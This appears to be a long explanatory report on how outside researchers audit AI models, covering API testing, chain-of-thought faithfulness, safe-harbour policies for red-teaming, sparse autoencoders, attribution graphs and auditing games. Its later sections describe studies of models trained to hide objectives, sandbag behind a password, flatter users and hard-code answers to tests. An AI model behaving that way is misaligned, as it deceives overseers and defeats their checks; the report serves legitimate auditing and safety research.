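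Comparing related models comes closest to showing where a behaviour originated. If the age gap appears only after the model is trained on human feedback, the researcher has strong reason to suspect that training. Without such comparisons, or at least an accurate account of the training, she may attribute the behaviour to the wrong cause. Bucknall and Trager give the example of the pseudonymous author janus, who in 2022 explained a model's behaviour on the assumption that its developer had trained it on human feedback. After publication, janus received credible evidence that the developer had not.

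By August 2024, developers offered parts of this proposal. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) found that many APIs allowed fine-tuning and that OpenAI returned scores for the five most likely words. Researchers often lacked access to models before safety training, families of models, and details of the filters around the models.

An API user may be testing filters and other components as well as the model. Harrington and Vermeulen describe how OpenAI's and Google's image generators added requests for diverse people to users' prompts. A researcher who did not know this could have attributed the resulting images to the model's weights or training data. Researchers can therefore rely on a stable model version only if the developer also freezes, or at least documents, the components around it.

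### Whether visible reasoning explains the answer

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some APIs return this text, often called a chain of thought. It looks like the explanation an affected person wants. If the loan model writes that the applicant has too little savings and then refuses her, savings would seem to be the reason.

Researchers test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful by asking a question with and without a hint such as "the answer is C". If the model switches to C when given the hint, the hint influenced its answer, and faithful reasoning should say so. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reviews one such test, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Both models date from early 2025, so the percentages may not hold for newer ones. The review also describes models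 that make a mistake in their written reasoning and still reach the right answer without noting a correction, even though the written steps lead to a different answer.

Planted hints are artificial, and success with them may not transfer to ordinary questions. Karvonen and colleagues cite a training method for more faithful explanations that gained 35 percentage points on planted hints but only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions. In their own experiments with reasoning models answering ordinary prompts, they also found reasoning that left out the cause of the behaviour.

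A model's written reasoning appears to be more reliable when the task requires it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research suggesting that reasoning tends to be faithful if the model could not do the task without it. It also cites evidence of "performative" reasoning, which continues long after the model's answer is fixed. A study discussed in *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) similarly found that answers depended more on the written reasoning when the problem required more computation, or when the developer had trained the model specifically to reason. Larger models without such training often produced answers that did not rely on their written reasoning. The reasoning given for a loan recommendation probably deserves little trust, since a model can make the recommendation without writing any.

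With prefilling, a researcher can test directly whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. She can cut the reasoning off early and ask for the answer, or insert an error and see whether the model carries it through to the end. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) uses the second method. If the answer stays the same whatever the reasoning contains, the reasoning probably did not produce it.

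*Position* (2026), a paper on making language models consistent with themselves, describes another test that needs only an ordinary API, in which the researcher changes whichever factor the model's reasoning presented as decisive. If the loan model's stated reason for a refusal is low savings, the researcher raises the savings and asks again. If the model still refuses, but the stated reason is now the applicant's short employment history, neither reason can be trusted. The researcher can also change the applicant's age, which the reasoning never mentioned, to see whether the decision changes. The reasoning text is useful mainly as a source of hypotheses for the matched queries described above.

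### Researcher programmes and practical obstacles

A single audit is fairly cheap. Karvonen and colleagues list Claude Opus at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. At those rates, 2,000 applications of 1,000 tokens each, with replies of 500 tokens, would cost $35. Testing 20 attributes separately on five models at the same prices would cost $3,500, which is a lot for a doctoral student. One such student, who designs model evaluations and was interviewed for Bucknall and Trager's study, named cost as a barrier to statistically significant results.

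Some developers subsidise this work. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, researchers can apply for up to $1,000 in API credits, valid for 12 months on any publicly available model. In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a fellowship for outside safety researchers, running from September 2026 to February 2027. Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* reports that fellows receive a stipend, computing support and API credits, but no access to the company's internal systems. A larger programme offers 100,000 academics free use of ChatGPT and is aimed mostly at mathematics and the sciences. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) notes that it does not meet AI researchers' central request, for weights and training data.

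These programmes make ordinary access cheaper but don't give researchers deeper access, and developers decide which researchers can take part. Harrington and Vermeulen warn that this lets companies favour research that suits their own priorities or poses less of a commercial threat. Their example is a US government programme that distributes donated computing resources to researchers. OpenAI gave it $1.25 million in credits for work on safety, evaluation and social effects. Anthropic also donated credits, but not for research on model safety.

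When a developer retires the version under study, nobody can repeat the audit, and a critic who has a different result cannot tell whether an error or a change of model caused it. Bucknall and Trager therefore wanted older versions to stay available after newer ones came out. In 2024, Google published discontinuation dates for its stable Gemini versions. This gives researchers time to finish a study, but it does not let others check the study after the version is discontinued.

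Researchers can also lose their accounts. Developers monitor API traffic for misuse, and a safety researcher trying to provoke harmful output looks the same as an attacker. Such bans seem fairly rare, but Harrington and Vermeulen report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney have all suspended accounts used for public-interest research. People who tested whether Midjourney's image generator would reproduce copyrighted material lost several paid accounts without a refund.

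Terms of use rule out some tests unless the provider approves them. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since 12 November, forbids users to bypass the model's safeguards without prior authorisation, including by instructing it to produce harmful outputs. It also forbids using outputs to train an AI model without permission, which could affect a researcher who wants to build a simple imitation of the model to study it, as Astra did with the clinical network. Anthropic may warn anyone it suspects of a violation, or slow down, suspend or ban their access. The rules don't clearly forbid the loan audit, which uses ordinary inputs, but testing whether prompts can get the model to help with a cyberattack would need approval.

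### The case for a safe harbour

Breaking the terms may also carry legal risks. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation and lets companies sue for losses. In 2021, the Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Van Buren v. United States*, holding that people entitled to access information do not break the law by accessing it for an improper purpose. Harrington and Vermeulen think that provoking bad output through a legitimate account is arguably only a breach of contract. But no clear rule covers AI safety tests, and they argue that the uncertainty discourages research. In 2022, the Justice Department promised not to prosecute good-faith security research, but this does not stop a company from suing or closing an account.

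*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, asks developers to commit to not taking legal action over good-faith research that follows their rules for disclosing flaws, and to not suspending researchers' accounts for it. ("Red teaming" means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) Supporters argue that, without these protections, the people with clear permission to test a model are mostly those its developer has chosen. Researchers who expect to embarrass the company have the most to fear from a ban, and their findings are the ones the company is least likely to produce itself.

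Several companies already protect people who report security flaws, such as a way to steal other users' data. This protection generally does not cover findings about bias or harmful advice, according to an article from the Knight First Amendment Institute. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), a company that runs schemes for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI testing, which binds only the organisations that adopt it. CyberScoop reports that the framework is meant to give people who study unintended AI behaviour the kind of protection that security researchers have.

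No leading developer seems to have published a detailed case against a safe harbour, but their policies imply some objections. If a company promises not to suspend researchers, attackers have a reason to pose as researchers. A tester who gets a model to produce instructions for a weapon then has those instructions, whatever her motives. Companies also want to make the final decision about who qualifies. Meta and Anthropic reserve "final and sole discretion" over whether a tester acted in good faith, which the Knight article says could deter honest researchers.

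Brundage and colleagues partly answer this by making immunity conditional on researchers showing that they followed published testing rules. Developers could promise this immunity by contract now, without waiting for legislation. Developers and event organisers have also handled the risk of misuse before. In 2023, Anthropic, Google, Cohere and OpenAI provided models for a public testing event at the DEF CON hacking conference, through APIs that did not ban people for inappropriate prompts. The organisers had participants work on secure laptops and report flaws through a set process. Anthropic now adjusts safeguards for approved users through verification programmes in cybersecurity and the life sciences.

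This vetting makes it harder for attackers to pose as researchers, but it also lets the developer choose who examines its model. Some vetting seems reasonable for tests that try to extract dangerous instructions, because the misuse objection is serious there. The objection is weak for audits like the loan example, where every prompt is an ordinary application and the worst output is an unfair refusal.

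## Examining a model's internal features

API tests can show that a loan model favours older applicants, but not what inside the model causes it to do so. Someone with the weights can run the model, record its activations and look for those that vary with the applicant's age. Most of a language model's neurons, the units that produce activations, respond to several unrelated things, so researchers usually look for patterns across many activations rather than a single one. Outside researchers mostly do this on open-weight models, while the best-known studies of closed models come from the developers' own staff.

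### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activations. To find out whether the loan model keeps track of age, she could run 2,000 applications through it and record the activation vector h, the list of activations at one layer, at the last word of each. The probe then learns to tell applicants under 26 from older ones:

p(under 26) = logistic(w · h + b)

Here w · h is a weighted sum of the activations, as in the toy loan model. Training the probe adjusts only w and b, not the model's own weights. If the probe also does well on new applications, the activations contain information about age.

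Detecting age with a probe does not show that age affects the decision. The application states the applicant's age, so the probe would probably succeed even if the model ignored age when deciding. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a probe shows that information can be decoded, not that the model uses it. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes how researchers used probes to catalogue a great deal of information between 2016 and 2019, and it urges care about what the presence of information proves. A probe also requires labelled examples of a concept that someone has thought of in advance, such as age, grammar or lying.

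### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no list of concepts. It is a small separate network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Behind it is the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, by giving each concept a direction and letting the directions overlap. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give the standard form:

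z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

- h is the activation vector, and ĥ is the SAE's reconstruction of it.
- z is a list of coefficients, one per feature, most of which should be zero.
- W_enc and b_enc compute the coefficients from h, and σ sets low values to zero.
- Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and b_dec is a constant.

Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty for using many features:

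loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α × penalty(z)

Suppose that h is (3.1, 3.9) and the dictionary has three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE gives the first two a coefficient of zero and the third a coefficient of 4.98. With no constant, the reconstruction is:

ĥ = 4.98 × (0.6, 0.8) ≈ (2.99, 3.98)

The squared error is about 0.02. If the penalty is the sum of the coefficients and α is 0.1, the loss is 0.02 + 0.1 × 4.98 ≈ 0.52. The SAE could reconstruct h perfectly as 3.1 × (1, 0) + 3.9 × (0, 1), but the loss would then be 0.1 × 7.0 = 0.70. Training therefore favours the single direction, despite its small error. If α were 0.005, the two-direction version would have the lower loss, at 0.035 compared with about 0.045. The features an SAE finds therefore depend partly on the value of α that the researcher chose.

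According to *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), SAEs for language models typically have between 16,384 and 262,144 features, and usually fewer than 1% are active on any input. Features are only numbered after training, so another language model usually reads the passages that activate each one and writes a short label, such as "mathematics" for a feature that responds to "integral", "derivative" and "algebra".

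### From Dallas to Austin

An SAE shows which features are active but not how they lead to an answer. An attribution graph links features from the words of the prompt to the output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a paper from Anthropic, build one as follows:

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE. Where an SAE rewrites activations, a transcoder imitates a computation. This one imitates the model's MLP layers, which process the information at each word, using features that each read from one layer and can write to all later ones.
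2. Run the prompt and record the active features. Where the imitation falls short of the real model, add an "error node" to make up the difference. Hold the attention patterns, which determine how information moves between words, at the values they had in the real model.
3. Compute the edge from each feature to each later one by multiplying the first feature's activation by the weight between them. If a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 4 and its weight to a "Texas" feature is 0.5, the edge is 2. All the edges into a feature add up to its activation before the threshold that decides whether it switches on.
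4. Remove the features and edges that contribute little to the output, and group similar features by hand.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". Haiku might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the state's capital, or it might have memorised a similar sentence.

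In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate others that push the model towards naming a capital city. Both groups then activate features that promote the word "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut alongside this two-step route.

The graph describes the transcoder's imitation of Haiku, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph on Haiku itself. After settling the labels and groups, they suppressed each group by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal activation. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but left the features for naming a capital largely unchanged, and the model answered with the capitals of other states. Suppressing "capital" weakened the features for naming a capital but left "Texas" largely unchanged. Suppressing the features for naming a capital led the model to give answers that were not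 capitals.

They then replaced the intermediate step. They identified Haiku's features for California by using the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". When they suppressed "Texas" and activated "California" in the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". This is a more demanding test than suppression alone, because general damage to a model can easily spoil an answer but would be unlikely to produce the capital of the state the researchers had inserted. For places that are not US states, they sometimes had to activate the new features more strongly to change the answer.

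*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) discusses another case from the same study that is closer to a decision someone might need explained. The researchers gave Haiku a description of a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. The graph linked the model's suggested follow-up question to features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model's leading suggestion changed to asking about decreased appetite, a sign of the alternative diagnosis of a biliary disorder.

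### Presence, label and cause

The explanation "The model refused her because its 'young applicant' feature was active" needs separate evidence for each of its three claims: that the feature is present, that its label is right, and that it caused the refusal.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | How it can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The feature is present | It activates on this input, and SAEs trained separately also find it | The direction is an accident of one training run |
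| The label is right | It activates on new and varied examples of the concept, and stays inactive on near misses | The label is too broad, too narrow or simply mistaken |
| The feature caused the output | Suppressing or replacing it in the real model changes the output as predicted, and similar changes to other features do not | The feature only accompanies the real cause |

A researcher can correctly show that a feature affected a decision but misidentify what the feature represents. Suppose the feature labeled "young applicant" actually responds to short account histories. Suppressing it might turn the refusal into an approval, which would be sound evidence that the feature caused the refusal. The researcher would still be wrong to report that the model had judged the applicant by her age.

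### Reconstruction error and unstable features

Even very large dictionaries leave part of the activations unexplained. Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, an average of 235 active features per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. A transcoder with 10 million features reduced the error to about 11.5% for a small 18-layer test model.

To measure how often the same features reappear, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations in the same order, changing only the random starting values. They counted two features as the same if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. With longer training, the second group shrank to about 8% of features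 and levelled off.

Removing unstable features did less damage to both the reconstruction and the model's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Unstable features tended to respond to punctuation and word fragments. Together, they covered much the same region of the activations in every run, which suggests that the region is real and each run divides it differently. One older type of SAE had almost no unstable features, but its reconstructions were worse.

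Anyone who explains a decision using SAE features should therefore report whether those features reappear when the SAE is retrained. A plausible label can't replace this check. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Few of the features were stable, but the labels could still score highly on automatic tests.

### Wrong labels

Kim and colleagues asked three interpretability researchers to sort all 16,384 features of one SAE for Google's Gemma-2-9B. The researchers judged that the automatic labels explained only 45 to 51% of the features well. Most of the others responded to a mixture of texts with no clear pattern, so no label could have fit them.

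These percentages are rough. Each expert gave a final verdict by hand on only about 90 to 110 features, and a classifier extended those verdicts to the rest. Kim and colleagues compared both kinds of verdict with a reference set, using a score where 1 is perfect. The experts' own verdicts scored between 0.60 and 0.65, and the classifier's scored below 0.30.

Some faults appear only when someone compares features. One expert found a feature that responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not to "state", which had its own feature. Each label looked accurate on its own, but a researcher who used the "sta" feature to find all such words would have missed the most common one.

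Other labels are wrong. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature publicly labeled as third-person singular verbs. Texts written to fit that label did not activate it. The feature instead responded to the word "Hates" in film titles.

People also misinterpret features. When Ameisen and colleagues studied how Haiku adds numbers, they first thought one feature represented sums ending in 5, but it actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They could find the error because they could check the feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Researchers can't do the same for a feature related to refusals, because they can't list every possible refusal.

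A label that is accurate in one language can also be unreliable in another. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested features of Gemma 3 on 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. Features labeled with a topic or meaning missed the Serbian version of a sentence up to four times as often as they missed an English paraphrase. They also missed Serbian in Cyrillic script up to 1.35 times as often as the same words in Latin script. Karne had selected features that worked in English and Russian, so the gap between languages is probably an upper bound. An auditor who used a "violent content" feature to monitor a chatbot could still miss much of the violent content that Serbian users see, and she couldn't tell this from the label.

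Short labels also fail to tell features apart. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) examined 722 features that people had labelled by hand and found only 235 different labels. One of them, "plural nouns", covered 101 features.

A second labelling method might expose doubtful labels. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to describe a feature from its direction alone, without example texts. They compared its descriptions with existing labels that had passed a strict quality filter. The descriptions agreed with the labels for 56% of features in a broad sample from a fairly early layer of Gemma 3. For a late layer, the best result was about 25%. Disagreement identifies features that need a closer look, although it does not show which description is wrong.

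### How much the graphs cover

As one measure of coverage, Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLP layers in their small test model with transcoder features. The modified model chose the same next word as the original on about 50% of a varied set of prompts. The test was fairly hard because they had left out prompts on which the original model was wrong or very confident.

Researchers use two scores for a graph of a single prompt. The replacement score, which averaged 0.61, is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the prompt through features rather than starting at an error node. The completeness score, which averaged 0.80, gives partial credit by measuring how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features rather than errors. Removing minor features to make a graph readable lowers the scores. In one example, a 55-node graph had a completeness of 0.70.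 On an open model, the pipeline in *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* produced simplified graphs for two questions about capitals, with average scores of 0.53 for replacement and 0.83 for completeness.

These scores do not measure whether anyone learned something from the graph. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

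One of several causes of these failures is that the original method takes attention patterns as given, so it cannot explain why the model attended to one part of the prompt rather than another. For example, Haiku had to choose the year the Second World War ended from three options. The graph showed that it answered "B" because a feature marked B as the correct answer, but not how the model identified 1945 as the right year. Researchers have since extended the graphs to attention, though many questions about attention remain open.

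A model's response to an unusual prompt can be hard to trace. When a user asked for malware in scrambled spelling, Haiku refused, but Ameisen and colleagues could not trace where the refusal came from because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes.

Graphs also normally leave out inactive features, and these can matter a great deal. In Haiku, features for familiar names suppress the features for being unable to answer. If a chatbot invents a fact about a living person, it may have done so because these "can't answer" features failed to activate. To find inactive features, a researcher has to compare the prompt with a similar one, such as one that replaces Michael Jordan with the made-up "Michael Batkin".

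### Public features, tracing tools and interpretable models

Outsiders can do some of this work because developers and researchers have published features along with the weights. Google's Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2 have SAEs for several Gemma models, and Llama Scope has them for Llama 3.1. The website Neuronpedia lets people browse many of these features. Each has a page with its label, texts that activate it and sometimes a score for the label.

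Neuronpedia's coverage is uneven. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) looked up 140 Gemma 3 features on the site and found no explanation for 27 of them. For Qwen 3.5, the site had features for only one layer. *Follow the Features* (2026) identified four features as the most useful for choosing training data. Three of them had no recorded activations, so readers could not check whether their labels were accurate. Neuronpedia can generate new labels, but some researchers cannot afford this.

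Researchers have also released tools for tracing how features interact. A public set of about 2.5 million transcoder features covers Gemma-2-2B, and *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) used it to generate attribution graphs through Neuronpedia's API. *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides software for training transcoders on other models. The pipeline in *ADAG* (2026) works directly with a model's neurons, grouping and describing them automatically. Anthropic has published interactive graphs for Haiku but not the model's weights.

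Developers can also build features into a model from the start. Steerling-8B, the model described in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, has an extra layer of named concepts just before its final output step. Its developers at Guide Labs first labelled more than a trillion tokens of text with a library of over 33,000 concepts. During training, the model learned to predict these concepts as well as the text. Another part of the layer captures whatever the named concepts miss.

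The contributions add up exactly to the logit for each possible word. If the word "approve" had a logit of 2.0, for example, the contributions might be +1.5 from "stable income", −0.4 from "short credit history" and +0.9 from everything without a name. A researcher can strengthen or weaken a concept and see how the output changes.

The concept layer makes up 4% of the model's weights. Guide Labs reports that Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark scores of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. This is good evidence that a small model can have such a layer without losing much capability. But the exact sum covers only the last step. An ordinary neural network still computes how strongly "stable income" applies, and the concept names come from an automatic labelling system that can make mistakes.

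### Checking a feature description without the weights

Readers of a feature's page on Neuronpedia can compare the label with the example texts, including those that activate the feature only weakly. If a feature labelled "medical advice" also responds to cooking and car repair, the label is too narrow. Readers can search for similar labels to see whether other features seem to track the same thing. For the models the site supports, they can also submit their own prompts and study the resulting graphs. They do not need a copy of the weights for this, but they have to trust that the site is running the listed model.

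The scores given to feature labels may be misleading. In the most common test, a language model uses the label to judge whether highlighted words in a text really activated the feature. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) compared the scores on Neuronpedia with those of a simple rule that ignores the label. The rule scored higher in 735 of 1,001 cases and lower in 89. A high score may therefore depend more on how the test arranged its examples than on the label. Researchers who treat public labels as correct answers also inherit the labels' errors. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reviewed 100 apparent failures by a model that describes features, and attributed 43.5% of them to poor labels.

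Readers can examine only what the developer of a closed model chose to publish. They can judge whether the example texts fit the labels and whether the account of the graph is consistent. Through an ordinary API, they could also name a small town and ask for the capital of its state, an answer the model is less likely to have memorised. Correct answers would fit the two-step account but not prove it. Readers could not repeat the swap from Texas to California, measure the reconstruction error or see the prompts for which the graphs explained nothing.

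### Whether feature accounts are selective stories

Much of the case for doubting the graphs comes from the researchers who made them. Lindsey and colleagues call their examples a biased sample of successes and their diagrams subjective simplifications, and they chose many of the labels and groups by hand. In tests, Ameisen and colleagues usually tried suppressing features over different ranges of layers and kept the range with the largest effect. With so many choices, a capable researcher could probably find a tidy explanation for many answers, including some that the model reached in another way.

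*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether SAEs find the right features, using artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions. In the more realistic of two versions, the SAEs explained 71% of the variation in the activations, but three of the four designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions. The fourth recovered 43%. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well even when most of its features are wrong.

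The researchers then trained SAEs on real language models while keeping some parts of the SAEs fixed at or near random values. If the standard tests measured real discoveries, these handicapped SAEs should have done much worse.

| Test | Ordinary SAE | SAE with parts at or near random values |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of automatic labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding known concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
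| Changing one fact in the model's output | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last row suggests that researchers can change a model's output just as precisely with features that are partly random. This weakens the usual argument that features must be real because changing them changes the output as expected. A successful intervention therefore does not prove that the SAE has found the units the model itself uses.

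A successful intervention shows that the direction the researcher changed affects the output, which is often enough to explain a decision. The California features changed Haiku's output from "Austin" to "Sacramento", whether or not they are the best way to divide up its activations. In a broader test, *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) found that intervening on features it had linked to storytelling lowered Gemma-2-2B's score on an English story-completion test by about 9 points but did not lower its scores on two tests of factual knowledge. It also found that a classifier using only the text of public feature labels could sort features into narrative categories better than chance, which suggests that the labels contain some real information.

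Anthropic's method guarantees that some of an intervention's effects on other features will match the graph, so Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's answer. Even these changes may only partly match predictions. When Haiku added 36 and 59, suppressing the feature for the 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, which seemed to make sense because 9 plus 9 ends in 8. By the same reasoning, suppressing the feature for the 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

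Ameisen and colleagues also checked the graphs more systematically. The strength of influence between two features in a graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the real model, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Predictions were reasonably good one layer after a change, but errors grew with each further layer. The graphs therefore seem to be a good source of hypotheses, and more useful for identifying what matters than for predicting the exact effect of a change.

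A researcher can more easily rule out selection if she commits to a prediction and then tests it on cases that nobody chose for their success. In the loan audit, she could suppress the supposed age feature while the model processes a thousand new pairs of applications. If the feature causes the 8-point gap in approvals, suppressing it should remove most of the gap, while suppressing other features of similar strength should have little effect on it.

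## Choosing how much access a question needs

Suppressing a suspected age feature requires the loan model's weights, which many developers refuse to share. Deeper access also takes up the developer's staff time and raises the risk of a leak, so an auditor needs to know which questions justify asking for it. People long argued about this mostly from principle, but since 2025 researchers have compared kinds of access by experiment, usually by planting a behaviour in a model and checking who can find it.

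### The case against auditing outputs alone

In early 2024, outside audits of leading closed models relied almost entirely on queries and outputs. Casper and colleagues argued that such audits cannot be rigorous, disputing a common industry view. Google, for example, had told EU lawmakers in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance, such as input and output testing, than direct access to its source code.

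Their argument has several premises:

- Nobody can try every input. Testers choose the inputs they think matter, so they miss failures with unusual triggers.
- Queries can show that a failure exists, but no finite number of them can rule one out.
- A developer that knows the tests can train the model to pass them and leave the underlying fault in place.
- Explanations drawn from outputs, including the model's own, are unreliable.
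- Outputs do not show whether the model or a filter around it is at fault.

Deeper access should help with each of these. With gradients, an auditor can calculate which changes to an input push the model towards failure instead of guessing. Several of the most effective attacks on closed models at the time were developed this way on an open model, then reused on the closed ones. Fine-tuning can bring back abilities that the developer tried to train away, and the training data can show where a fault began.

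Casper and colleagues use political sycophancy as an example of ruling out a failure. An auditor with only an API can hold many conversations and report that the model never pandered in them. An auditor with access to the activations can train a probe to tell whether the user has revealed conservative or liberal views. If the probe fails, the model probably doesn't represent the user's politics and so can't tailor its answers to them. This is better evidence than many conversations without pandering, provided the probe is good enough to find the information when it is there.

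The premises about untested inputs are almost true by logic alone, and later work has not overturned them. But they don't establish whether people with deeper access find more. Casper and colleagues call deeper access "necessary but not sufficient" for rigour. They also warn that a weak audit can be worse than none, because it gives the public unfounded confidence.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team plants a behaviour in a model and another team tries to find it without knowing what it is. The organisers know the right answer, which nobody does in a real audit.

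In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to seek high scores from its training system in ways its developers would not want, and to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) attributes the difference to access to the weights and training data, since the team that failed had only an API. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that sparse autoencoders could recover the objective, but asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions.

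This game shows that people who don't know what they are looking for can sometimes find a planted objective. People often cite it as proof that auditors need the weights, which a game with four teams cannot provide. If access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there would be a one in four chance that it was the API-only team. That team may also have been less skilled, or investigated less promising ideas. And because the successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, the result does not separate the value of the two.

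It also tested only one model, which did contain something hidden, so it could not measure false alarms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included harmless models for this reason. "Sandbagging" means hiding an ability during a test. A team of three or four people at the UK AI Security Institute and its partner organisations prepared five models, two of which did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The team also gave the models odd but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives.

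The auditors, another team of three or four, first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and apply probes to the activations. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagging model and wrongly classifying all three harmless models as sandbagging. They then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, and classified two correctly, fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

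The auditors had far more access than an ordinary API provides, but they still could not reliably identify the sandbaggers. Their probes correctly flagged one sandbagger but also reacted to double negatives, and the team struggled to decide which readings to trust. Training was more useful. Training on a single worked example of a correct answer brought the sandbaggers up to full performance, but it sometimes improved harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

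Taylor and colleagues had one team of auditors and ten models, including those in a practice round, so they do not estimate how often such an audit would succeed. The people who made the models were also trying to beat the auditors. This reasonably imitates a dishonest developer, but a model that acquired the same fault by accident might be easier to catch.

### AuditBench and the tools that do not help

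Human auditors are scarce and cannot play the same game twice, so Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI agent that could repeat the game thousands of times. They built 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents that describe the behaviour. They then trained each model not to confess, using a milder or a stronger method, which made four versions for each behaviour.

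The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model and then submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right, which is fairly generous. Every tool had 16 runs on each model, or 896 in all.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, with a helper | 58.0% |
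| Making the model write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilling the model's reply, with a helper | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from a standard automated audit | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper is a second AI model that writes many varied prompts for the tool, runs them and gives the results to the agent. In raw text completion, the audited model continues a text without the markers that divide a chat into turns, so it may output information it has learned to withhold as an assistant.

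White-box tools performed worse. Sheshadri and colleagues tried five, including sparse autoencoders. On models trained on documents with the milder suppression, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger suppression, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. Averaged over all four kinds of model, an agent with a white-box tool did about as well as one that could only chat.

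The problem was often how the agent used the tool. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and trace it to several habits. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. When it could prefill a reply, it often chose words that the model would probably have said anyway. Some tools misled the agent. After reading the summaries from the automated audit, it questioned the model about a third as often as usual, and in half of these runs it used its questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Honesty steering made models admit to faults they did not have.

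The agent could also fail to understand good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by hard-coding the answers to the tests. A sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which were closely related to the cheating, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and coding. A hypothesis is fairly easy to check once someone has thought of it, but a list of active features does not provide one.

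The sparse autoencoder did help with other behaviours. One set of models was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. On one version, the agent found this in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone. Adding the sparse autoencoder raised this to 8, because features about AI governance prompted the agent to ask about policy. The agent found it in 15 runs using text completion with a helper.

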